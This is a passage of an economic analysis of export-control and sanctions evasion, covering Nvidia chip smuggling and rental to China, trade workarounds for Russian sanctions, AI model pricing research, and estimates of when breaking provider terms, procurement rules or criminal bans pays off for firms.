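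Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). That month, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder.

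The maximum civil fine for breaking US export controls is $374,474 per violation, according to the unsigned Compute Law Blog, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. The Export Control Reform Act also allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. But CNAS found that past smuggling of American technology to China had rarely led to any civil or criminal penalty.

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $400,000 and sells it for $800,000. If the smuggler faces a 25% chance of an $800,000 fine, the expected fine is $200,000, or half the profit. The true chance is probably lower, because Epoch AI's detection rate includes smuggling that only journalists have uncovered. At the prices quoted in December 2026, fines would hardly matter, so the main deterrents would be prison and losing the goods.

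The companies that end up with the chips seem to face less risk than the smugglers. American prosecutors can reach a Supermicro executive in the United States far more easily than a buyer in Beijing. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand. He said Moonshot probably used them to train its models, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later.

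### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent export-controlled AI chips in a foreign data centre instead of smuggling them. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that chips could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Some people disputed that this was lawful, and Kratsios counted Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand as a violation.

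On November 19, 2026, a new rule closed much of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which is enough computing power for a small business but not for training a leading model. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

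Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, so a Chinese company still renting from one of them in December 2026 is not necessarily evading export controls. Morrison Foerster also calls the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "significant but contestable".

Within days of the rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to CNBC's sources, quoted in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). The rent for a B300 in the United States fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. In China, where companies could not lawfully use the chip, rents rose by nearly 10% from the middle of November. Some of the American fall may have come before the rule, but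 the rise in China makes it likely that the rule contributed.

*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power on which it trains its models and prefers foreign providers. The company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign access, unnamed sources said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chips are not the only cause of delay. Z.ai's next large model is also late, and one source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation.

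If Moonshot's forecast is right and applies to other Chinese developers, Chinese models could fall about a year behind American ones instead of half a year. That would make Claude more attractive to Chinese companies, so tighter chip controls could lead more of them to break Anthropic's ban.

### Why a lawful route reduces smuggling

A company that can lawfully rent a B300 abroad gains little from smuggling one. The $3 million quoted for a smuggled server would pay for almost six years of renting eight chips at the American rental rate, which normally includes electricity and maintenance. If the company can no longer rent abroad, its best legal alternative may be a Chinese chip, and it then gains much more from smuggling.

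The clearest evidence that a permitted chip can draw buyers away from smuggled ones comes from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier export controls. In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 too. Over the next three months or so, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to the Financial Times. When Washington lifted the restriction in July, demand on the gray market appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. Smugglers' customers most wanted the far stronger B200, so a permitted chip may not need to match the banned one to draw some buyers away. The fall may not have lasted, because the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

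Even so, smuggling was widespread in 2024 and 2025, when renting abroad was usually lawful. Some buyers probably could not send their data overseas or did not want to depend on a foreign supplier that the US government could cut off. Black-market prices had also doubled by June 2026, five months before the new rule. Lawful rental may still have limited smuggling.

Some companies that lose a lawful route to American chips turn to Chinese chips rather than smugglers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. Large companies like these may have more to fear from American sanctions than startups do, and their orders could help Chinese chipmakers improve.

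### How evasion responds to a larger gain

Chip prices show what some buyers will pay, but not how many more would break the rules if the gain were larger. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2004) measured this for a different offence, hiding imports from Chinese customs.

Hong Kong and mainland China both record the goods that Hong Kong exports to the mainland. Traders have little reason to lie in Hong Kong, which is a free port, but in China they pay less tax if they declare less. For each product, Fisman and Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports with China's recorded imports and called the difference the evasion gap. They then checked whether the gap was larger for products with higher taxes.

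Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a 3% increase in the evasion gap, the ratio of exports recorded by Hong Kong to imports recorded by China. For example, Hong Kong might record $100 million in exports of a product and China $90 million in imports. If an otherwise similar product had the same recorded exports but a tax rate 10 points higher, China would record only about $67 million in imports.

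A response this strong can stop a tax increase from raising much revenue. If the tax rises from 34% to 35%, the government collects about 3% more on each dollar that traders declare, but they declare about 3% less. The median rate in the study was 34%, and evasion rose especially steeply above that rate, according to NBER's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2002), a summary of an early draft.

Traders also seem to have declared highly taxed goods as similar products with lower taxes. The evasion gap for a product was smaller when closely related products had higher taxes, which would happen if traders were bringing some of those related products into China under the lower-taxed product's name.

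This is among the clearest measurements of how evasion responds to the gain, because the gain is the tax a trader avoids, which is known exactly. The same customs service checks all the products, so the risk of being caught probably varies much less than the tax does. The method also does not rely on confessions or arrests. Hong Kong and China may value goods differently or record them in different months, but such errors would distort the result only if they were larger for highly taxed products.

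However, the tax rates that Fisman and Wei studied were not set at random. Highly taxed products may also be easier to hide or misdescribe, which would make the tax's effect on evasion look larger than it is. The study also measures the value of hidden goods, not the number of firms that hide them, so the same result could come from many traders starting to cheat or from a few each hiding more.

Checking Megaspeed's imports against the chips at its sites is a similar method, because it compares two records of the same goods.

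### Advantage, cost, penalty and share

Nobody has measured how much more a Chinese company gets done with smuggled Nvidia chips than with Chinese ones. Buyers usually paid 50% to 100% above the official price in 2024 and 2025, and sellers asked for far more by late 2026. In Fisman and Wei's study, the advantage was the tax avoided, which was often at least a third of the goods' value.

Most of the final buyer's cost of evading export controls is included in the price of the chip. The buyer may also have to do without the manufacturer's support.

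Smugglers risk up to 20 years in prison, large fines and the loss of their goods. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but the chance of punishment is unknown and probably lower. Buyers in China face little direct risk of prosecution.

Smuggled chips probably supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though the share could be well below that or more than half. The share of Chinese companies that use them is unknown, because a few large buyers could account for most of the total.

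## Companies that trade around sanctions on Russia

Chinese buyers of smuggled chips face little risk of prosecution, but a European company that knowingly sells a banned machine to Russia through a middleman risks criminal charges. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States and their allies banned exports to Russia of weapons, advanced technology, much industrial equipment and luxury goods. By the end of that year, the EU had fully or partly banned exports in 2,182 product categories.

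China and Türkiye imposed no sanctions on Russia, so a Turkish company breaks no Turkish law by selling its own pumps there, even where a German company could not lawfully do so. Much of the trade that weakens the sanctions is therefore lawful where the seller is based, and does not count as evasion. The seller may still risk secondary sanctions, which a government imposes on foreigners who trade with its target. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) explains that the most severe US penalty is to cut a company off from the American financial system.

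### Goods lost on the way to Central Asia

The best-documented route for evasion runs through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. A dealer in one of these countries can import European goods and send them on to Russia with few checks. A cheaper method is to declare a shipment for Kyrgyzstan, send it overland, and unload it in Russia on the way.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, looked for both methods in monthly trade records from January 2017 to December 2023. They simultaneously compared sanctioned goods with other goods, exports to the three countries with exports to the rest of the world, and the months before the sanctions with the months after. If Kazakhs had just had more money to spend, their imports of sanctioned and other goods should have risen together.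 If demand for sanctioned goods had grown everywhere, exports to the rest of the world should have risen too.

After the sanctions began, EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. Exports of the two kinds of goods had followed similar trends before the war. New supply routes appeared within two to four months.

Chupilkin and colleagues looked for shipments that never arrived by comparing the exports European countries recorded with the imports the three countries recorded, much as Fisman and Wei had done for Hong Kong and China. Before 2022, the two records nearly matched for a typical product. In each of 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods were recorded as exports but not as imports. These missing goods made up roughly half of the unusual rise in exports. For one category of engine parts, recorded imports fell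 from 95% of recorded exports in 2021 to 17% in 2022.

Not all of the rise was evasion. Customs categories are broad, so one counted as sanctioned may include lawful goods. For example, the EU banned exports of champagne but not prosecco. Some Kazakh companies may have bought European goods from Russian distributors before the war and then started ordering them directly, but this switch would not explain goods that never reached Kazakhstan.

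The rise in exports to the three countries made up for less than 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. But in over 450 product categories it made up for more than half of the fall, and in portable computers for all of it.

To replace lost Western trade, Russian buyers relied more on substitutes than on the original Western brands. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues) tracked the trademarks on goods entering Russia. Increased imports of industrial and dual-use goods (with both civilian and military uses) from neutral countries' brands made up for 23% to 39% of the drop in Western trade. Western brands sold through middlemen made up for a further 20%. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries without sanctions had fully replaced a third of sanctioned products and two thirds of the strategic ones. These figures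 count products rather than their value, so they may overstate how much trade was replaced if the products hardest to replace were also the most valuable.

Stricter rules reduced the missing trade but did not end it. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Losses of these goods then fell relative to losses of other goods, which suggests that traders responded to the higher risk.

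### What Russian buyers paid

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers use other countries' export records to estimate what it pays for imports. They divide the value of the goods by their number or weight to get an average price. This average also rises if buyers switch to a better or larger version of a product, so it can overstate how much more they pay for the same thing.

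*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a paper from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found that prices of sanctioned goods had risen, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia rose 76% in value between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell 13%, so the average price doubled. The average price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled, according to Fortune (2025). The Moscow Times (2025) reported that a source close to the Russian government had described China's behaviour to Reuters as sometimes "outright robbery".

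The highest estimate comes from the Kyiv School of Economics' *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), which covers 50 types of goods that matter most to Russia's arms industry, such as computer chips and machine tools. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for these goods, a premium of about 300%.

| Comparison | Price difference | Source |
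|---|---|---|
| Export-controlled Chinese goods, 2021 to 2024 | Up 87% to Russia, 9% elsewhere | Korhonen and Simola |
| Sanctioned Turkish exports to Russia and other Turkish exports | Up 25% to 55% | Fortune |
| War-critical goods from China, Russia and China's other customers | About 300% | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| War-critical goods from all suppliers, Russia and the world price | Under 50% for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
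| Exports from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Russia, before and after sanctions | Up about 70% | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Sanctioned goods made in Türkiye, same firm and product | Up about 5% | Corsetti and colleagues |

The two figures from Kyiv can both be right because they use different benchmarks. Suppose China charges Russia $40 for a part and most other customers $10, while the average world price is $30. Russia then pays 300% more than those customers but only 33% more than the world price. Russia also bought some goods from other countries at little or no premium, which lowered the overall figure.

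The 300% also includes a premium that Russia already paid before the war, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities. If Russia paid double in 2021, for example, the price changes that Korhonen and Simola found would have raised the premium to about 240% by 2024. So the two studies may not disagree much about how far prices rose. Risinger and Hilgenstock also warn that their result depends heavily on how they combine prices and treat extreme values.

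The Turkish figures suggest that part of these premiums comes from changes in which goods were sold and who sold them. Corsetti and colleagues had records for individual firms, so they could track what the same firm charged Russian buyers for the same product. That price rose by only about 5% for sanctioned goods, relative to prices for buyers in other countries. But they left out foreign goods that Turkish traders resold, which may include some of the products Russia needed most.

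There seems to be strong evidence that Russian companies paid premiums of tens of percent for controlled goods. A premium of 300% is probably realistic for some products, such as machine tools, for which Russia has few suppliers outside China, but it is a poor estimate of how much extra a typical Russian company paid because of sanctions.

### What a premium says about value and risk

As with smuggled chips, a large premium may imply only a small minimum gain for the buyer. Suppose a factory needs $50,000 worth of bearings to make vehicles worth $10 million. If the price of bearings quadruples, the factory pays $150,000 more, which is only 1.5% of the value of its output. It would pay that to avoid stopping production, so we can infer little from the purchase about how much more it would have paid.

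Evading sanctions is profitable for a middleman only if the premium exceeds the costs, including the risk of punishment. Suppose a trader buys European equipment for $100,000 and sells it in Russia for $170,000. Transport and fees cost $20,000, which leaves $50,000. If being caught would cost the trader $1 million, the shipment is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 5%. A trader who keeps making such shipments must think the risk is lower than that, and may think it is close to zero.

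The same reasoning does not apply to a Chinese factory that sells its own machine tools to Russia. It may break no law at home, so it does not need a premium to cover the risk of prosecution. It can charge more mainly because its Western competitors have left. The fear of secondary sanctions may also raise its price. But Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium after December 2023, when the United States threatened to impose them on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry.

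Sanctions also made it harder to pay and get paid, even when the trade was lawful. Among Turkish firms that had sold to Russia before the war and continued afterwards, the share of exports that customers paid for in advance rose by about 6 percentage points, from 18% before the war. Firms also invoiced less often in dollars and euros and more often in Turkish lira.

### Which French exporters stopped

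In *Worth the pain?*, Crozet, Hinz and colleagues (2020) studied how individual firms responded to earlier sanctions on Iran and Russia. They used monthly customs records of all French exporters from two years before to two years after each set of sanctions. After the EU tightened its sanctions on Iran in January 2012, the average number of French firms exporting there each month fell from 457 to 276. After the August 2014 sanctions on Russia, the number exporting there fell from 1,922 to 1,480. They estimated that sanctions reduced the number of French exporters to Iran by 39% and to Russia by 23%.

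The firms that remained may have been trading legally, because the 2014 sanctions on Russia mainly restricted military and dual-use goods, some oil equipment and finance. A French company could still sell many other products. Some of the firms that left did so for reasons other than obeying French law. Russia banned European food in retaliation, and companies that sold mostly consumer goods were especially likely to stop.

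Firms whose products relied heavily on trade finance were also more likely to leave both countries. Trade finance includes letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter once the goods have been shipped. A company could have a lawful product and a customer but no bank willing to handle the payment.

Large firms exporting to Iran were more likely to stop than small ones, but size made no difference among firms exporting to Russia. Crozet and colleagues suggest that large firms have more reputation to protect and attract more political pressure. They contrast this with Haidar's finding that sanctions hit small Iranian exporters harder than large ones. Large Iranian companies had the resources to get round sanctions and little reputation in the West to lose. Size may therefore make evasion easier for firms in the sanctioned country but riskier for firms in countries that impose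 the sanctions.

Experience helped some firms stay in sanctioned markets. Firms already selling to Iran avoided about a fifth of the sanctions' effect, because they did not have to pay the higher costs of entering the market. Firms with experience in other unstable countries were less likely to leave Russia. Users of blocked websites showed a similar pattern.

Some firms may have evaded the sanctions. Firms that also exported to Iran's or Russia's neighbours were a little over one percentage point more likely to stop exporting directly to the sanctioned country. Crozet and colleagues suspect that some of them switched to selling through those neighbours. However, the records do not show where the goods ended up, and a firm with customers in Kazakhstan could have lawfully replaced its Russian sales with sales there.

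Only a few firms may have had much to gain from getting around the export bans. Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, found that after the 2022 sanctions the bans cost French companies little in total, but a few firms and industries bore most of the loss. The average loss across all exporters would therefore understate how tempted those firms were.

### Indian refiners and discounted oil

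The advantage is easier to see with oil, because price-reporting agencies publish the discount on Russian crude in dollars per barrel. The EU stopped most imports of Russian crude by sea in December 2022, when the G7 countries also introduced a price cap. Russia largely redirected its shipments to other markets, according to research that Chupilkin and colleagues cite. India, which had bought little Russian oil before the war, became one of the largest customers.

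These purchases were generally lawful because India had not imposed sanctions and the price cap restricted Western shippers and insurers rather than Indian refiners. A refiner could still face US penalties if it dealt with a ship or seller on the US sanctions list.

The discount on Russian oil was large in 2022 but had shrunk to a few dollars a barrel by 2025, while Indian purchases remained high. By then, refiners had found suppliers, ships and ways to pay, so a small discount was enough to keep them buying.

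On October 22, 2025, the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and gave their customers about a month to finish existing business. Indian refiners that kept buying from either company risked secondary sanctions. Reliance Industries, a large private refiner, stopped importing Russian crude for its export refinery. India's imports of Russian oil fell towards the end of the year, even though the discounts on it widened. They did not stop, partly because refiners could buy from Russian sellers that were not sanctioned.

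Purchases thus fell as the discount grew, which suggests that the higher expected penalty outweighed the higher gain. A discount of a few dollars justifies only a small risk of sanctions. In an invented example, a refinery that buys 100,000 barrels a day at a $3 discount saves about $110 million a year. If secondary sanctions would cost its owner $5 billion, the purchases stop being worthwhile once the yearly chance of sanctions exceeds 2.2%. At a $10 discount, the refinery saves $365 million a year and the threshold rises to 7.3%.

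### Why multinationals and banks do more than the law requires

Corsetti and colleagues compared Turkish companies' exports to Russia with their exports elsewhere from January 2021 to December 2023. After Russia invaded Ukraine, exports to Russia rose by about 33% relative to other destinations. More than 8,000 firms in Türkiye without Western owners began selling there, while companies in Türkiye that were at least 10% Western-owned held back.

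Western-owned firms in Turkey held back most on unsanctioned goods. Relative to exports elsewhere, they cut their exports of these goods to Russia by about 20%, while firms without Western owners raised theirs by 22%. Turkish law still allowed both groups to sell sanctioned goods to Russia, and these exports rose by 15% for Western-owned firms and 41% for the others.

American ownership made the greatest difference. Across all goods, exports to Russia fell by about 72% at US-owned firms but rose by 22% at EU-owned ones. There were few US-owned firms, so the 72% figure may depend on a few companies. The Western-owned firms' restraint remained when the researchers accounted for firm size and sales to Western countries.

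Corsetti and colleagues expressed the Western-owned firms' reluctance as a tax that would have reduced their exports by the same amount. The answer depends on how strongly trade responds to price:

| Fall in trade for each 1% rise in cost | Equivalent tax |
|---|---|
| 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 2.0% | 14.3% |
| 0.76% | 42.2% |

This is one of the few attempts to measure how much firms fear penalties and damage to their reputation, which are p × L and R in the break-even formula. It covers only lawful trade, so the figure for a crime would probably be higher. The range is also less certain than it looks. The calculation divides the lost exports by what the firms sold before the war. Dividing instead by what they would have sold without the extra caution would give a range of about 4% to 33%. Corsetti and colleagues used another method in their June 2025 slides and got 25% to 376%.

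The same Western-owned firms increased their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan as fast as other firms in Türkiye did, and some of those goods may have gone on to Russia. Because the increase was no faster than other firms', Corsetti and colleagues conclude that the Western-owned firms had withdrawn from Russia rather than rerouted their sales. But these firms were less cautious where a link to Russia would be harder to prove.

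*To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split in other neutral countries. Multinationals headquartered in sanctioning countries reduced their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, while domestic companies increased theirs. Companies that sold more to sanctioning countries also complied more. In India, Mexico, Pakistan and Vietnam, the multinationals were less likely than domestic companies to get bank finance for trade with Russia, according to a summary by the Cato Institute.

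Banks have especially strong reasons to refuse these deals, because they earn little from each one and can lose far more. Suppose a bank earns $10,000 for handling a $1 million shipment, and would lose $500 million in fines and business if the shipment broke sanctions. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of that is above 0.002%. Even if the shipment is probably lawful, confirming this may cost more than the $10,000 fee, so the cheapest policy is to refuse all business with Russia.

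A small trader making $50,000 on the same shipment may own only $200,000 in assets. If the worst the trader fears is losing those assets, the deal is worthwhile as long as the chance of detection is below 25%. After a penalty, the trader may be able to open another company in a relative's name. The threat of prison would change this calculation, but mainly for people the authorities can arrest.

Cautious banks limit what small traders can do. Chupilkin and colleagues found that exports of sanctioned goods to the three transit countries rose much less for products that usually need letters of credit. Traders could evade the sanctions more easily with goods that customers paid for directly, because no bank had to examine the deal.

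### Advantage, cost, penalty and share

Russian buyers often paid tens of percent above normal prices for controlled goods, and for some war-critical goods they paid about four times as much as China's other customers. Nobody has measured how much more these buyers produced than they would have with the best lawful substitute. Indian refiners' advantage from buying Russian oil had shrunk to a few dollars a barrel by 2025.

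The full cost of evasion is unknown. The average price of exports from the three transit countries to Russia rose by about 70%. That increase includes middlemen's costs and profits as well as changes in the mix of goods. Sellers also had to arrange payment without the usual banks.

Penalties range from prosecution in Europe to exclusion from the American financial system, but the chance of either is unknown. Western-owned firms in Türkiye were trading lawfully, yet the fear of penalties and a damaged reputation affected them about as much as a 5% to 42% tax would have.

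The share of companies that evaded the sanctions is also unknown. Trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan replaced less than 10% of the sanctioned goods that Europe had stopped selling to Russia directly, but this is a share of trade, not of companies.

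## How large the advantage has to be

For a firm that does much of its work with AI, a lead of about half a year is probably enough to make breaking a provider's terms of service worthwhile. The same lead rarely justifies breaking a government contract or a criminal law, at least for a large firm that could realistically be caught. Nobody has measured these thresholds, so the estimates below combine the costs and penalties in the seven cases with research on what buyers pay for better models.

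### The seven cases side by side

An empty cell means that nobody has published a usable figure.

| What was forbidden | By whom | Advantage | Cost of evading | Penalty | Share that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in China | Anthropic | About half a year, often at a 70–90% discount | | Closed account | 23% of a sample of AI research projects |
| Claude for staff | Pentagon, Alibaba | | Home subscription; almost impossible on classified networks | Lost job or contract at the Pentagon | |
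| DeepSeek in federal work | US government | A fourteenth of Claude Fable 5's token price, for a weaker model | | Lost contract, triple damages | |
| Blocked websites and ChatGPT | Governments, OpenAI | About $3 a month to students new to VPNs | $0–26 a month | Close to none | From a fifth of Chinese preprints to nine tenths of VKontakte users |
| Unlicensed software | Copyright law | Licence fee, about 0.1% of a mid-sized firm's revenue | A download and some malware | Up to four years in prison in Hong Kong, rarely applied | 37% of programs worldwide |
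| Nvidia chips in China | US government | Worth a 50–100% premium to buyers | Mostly included in the price | Up to 20 years in prison for smugglers, little for buyers | About a third of China's AI computing power |
| Sanctioned goods in Russia | EU, US and allies | Worth tens of percent extra to buyers | Mostly included in the price | Prosecution, or exclusion from American finance | Under 10% of lost European exports, through three countries |

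The last column mixes people, papers, programs, computing power and trade. None of its figures is a share of firms.

### What separates high from low evasion

The size of the advantage explains little about whether organisations evade a ban. Evasion was common where the gain was $3 a month or 0.1% of revenue. At the Pentagon, where one official found Claude twelve times as fast as the government's own system, most staff seem to have complied. But the seven cases differ in too many ways to show what caused the difference. Comparisons within a case are more useful, because the advantage stays roughly the same while something else changes.

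Who bears the penalty seems to matter most. Western-owned firms in Türkiye held back from lawful trade with Russia while their local competitors expanded it, probably because their Western owners had more to lose. In chip smuggling, the middleman takes the legal risk and charges for it, so the threat of a long prison sentence affects the Chinese buyer mainly by raising the price.

Middlemen can also make evasion quick. A relay's customer needs only a WeChat account, whereas sanctioned goods that require a bank's letter of credit are much harder to trade. Middlemen do best where their own government tolerates them, as in China.

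A better permitted substitute reduces the temptation to break a ban, even if it doesn't match the banned product. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Nvidia could sell its weaker H20 chip in China again, and Ukrainians who could use Facebook posted less on the banned site VKontakte.

Individuals are hard to detect and have little to lose, while large firms leave invoices and employ people who might report them. However, evidence on French and Iranian exporters suggests that size discourages evasion mainly where the firm's own country supports the ban. Ant, with its Singapore entity, is more like the large Iranian firms.

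### How AI buyers respond to price and quality

Lawful customers' choices show how much a better or cheaper model is worth to them when nobody risks a penalty. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. A 2026 update by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis gives the same price difference.

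Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also used OpenRouter data. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, they calculated that customers could cut their costs by more than 70% and get higher benchmark scores by switching to better open models. Either benchmarks miss much of what customers want, or many customers do not look for savings. In both cases, even a large price gap may not persuade a firm to switch, let alone to break a rule.

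Estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price differ mainly because researchers compare different things. *State of AI* (2026) compared different models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Better models usually cost more, which hides much of the effect. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model, and found that a 10% price cut raised a host's traffic by about 11%. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, grouped each developer's models into classes and found that a 10% price cut raised use of a class by about 8%, or 11% under another plausible assumption about the size of the market.

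Discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, its customers paid 60% less for GPT-5.6 Terra and 90% less for GPT-5.6 Luna during most of a 19-day offer. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but by only a tenth for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no discount at the time. All three models were less than three weeks old when the offer began, so use of Terra and Luna might have grown anyway, but Sol's slow growth suggests that the discounts caused most of the increase. Chinese relays sell Claude at similar discounts, so low prices may account for much of their business.

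Buyers also differ in how much quality they need. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used models that scored an average of 0.51 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, while people translating text used models that averaged 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, so most translators would lose almost nothing if the best models were banned.

Customers of closed models seldom treat open ones as a replacement. Lisk estimates that when the price of one closed product rises by 10%, use of another closed product rises by about 1.3% and use of an open one by less than 0.1%. A Chinese firm that obeys all three American bans has to make this switch from closed to open if its best permitted substitute is open-weight.

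Two models that are equally good on average may suit different people. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated users' tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena. In their simulation, 53% of users were better served by some model other than the best one on average. But giving each user their own best model beat giving everyone the same model in only 55% of comparisons. So some users would lose a little by obeying a ban even if the banned model were no better on average.

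### What half a year of progress is worth

The break-even formula uses the lead as a share of the value of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives the most direct way to convert a lead into that share. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 models assigned at random. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by about 8%. A half-year lead would then save about 4%, or $40,000 a year on $1 million of professional work.

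This figure may be too high. The 8% was only just statistically significant. It may also include some of the benefit of having any AI at all, because Merali treated workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. Newer models also did not improve the quality of the work people did with them.

For programming in late 2026, 4% is more likely to be too low than too high. Merali's participants used an ordinary chatbot with few tools, whereas current models can carry out long tasks largely on their own. Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A month's lead may therefore be worth more now than it was for many of the models Merali tested.

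Market prices provide a rough check on Merali's estimate. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the Artificial Analysis index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. At that rate, an 18-point lead, like the one American models held in December 2026, would double the price. A firm that pays $50,000 a year for the weaker model would pay another $50,000 for the stronger one, which is 5% of $1 million of work. This agrees with Merali's estimate partly by luck, because the $50,000 is invented and Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests.

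The 4% applies only to work done with the model. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, reported that American executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 2.25% over three years. If AI adds so little, a six-month lead can't raise a whole firm's productivity by 4%.

For the estimates below, a half-year lead is worth 4% of the work. Plausible values range from about 1% for routine office tasks to perhaps 15% for long programming tasks, but the upper figure is a guess.

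### Estimates for three kinds of ban

The figures in this part are this report's own inferences. They are for a small firm where the model affects $1 million of work a year, roughly the work of ten professionals, and a large firm where it affects $100 million a year. In both cases, the forbidden and permitted models cost the same, and the firm has no scruples about breaking rules.

If a provider closes a firm's accounts, the firm loses about 1% of a year's work. A contractor that breaks a procurement rule loses future profits from its government contracts. Under a criminal ban, the loss includes fines, customers and the amount the people in charge would pay to stay out of prison. The last four columns give the break-even gap at different yearly chances of being caught.

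| Ban and firm | Yearly friction | Loss if caught | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's terms, small | $15,000 | $10,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Provider's terms, large | $500,000 | $1 million | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Procurement rule, small | $15,000 | $500,000 | 1.6% | 2% | 6.5% | 27% |
| Procurement rule, large | $500,000 | $200 million | 0.7% | 2.5% | 21% | Over 100% |
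| Criminal law, small | $50,000 | $3 million | 5% | 8% | 35% | Over 100% |
| Criminal law, large | $2 million | $1 billion | 3% | 12% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

The chance of being caught hardly matters under a provider's terms, because friction makes up most of the cost, but it matters more than any other factor under the other two bans. If it rises from 1% to 10%, the large contractor's break-even gap rises from 2.5% to 21%.

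The next table uses ranges instead of single values. Large firms are more likely to be detected under the procurement rule and the criminal law because more of their staff could report them. Under a provider's terms, the ranges reflect friction of $5,000 to $45,000 for the small firm and $500,000 to $2.5 million for the large one.

| Ban | Firm | Yearly chance of being caught | Break-even gap | Weakest input |
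|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's terms | Small | 50% | 1–5% | The harm from poor answers and exposed data |
| Provider's terms | Large | 50% | 1–3% | The cost of a secure foreign route |
| Procurement rule | Small | 1–10% | 2–7% | The chance of being caught |
| Procurement rule | Large | 5–25% | 10–50% | How many contracts the firm would lose |
| Criminal law | Small | 1–10% | 8–35% | What the owner would pay to avoid prison |
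| Criminal law | Large | 5–25% | Over 50% | Whether prosecutors would act |

A half-year lead, at 4%, is worth enough for the large firm and most small firms to break a provider's terms, which fits the behaviour of Ant and ByteDance. It is not worth enough for a large contractor to defy a government ban, which fits the behaviour of the contractors that followed the Pentagon's order.

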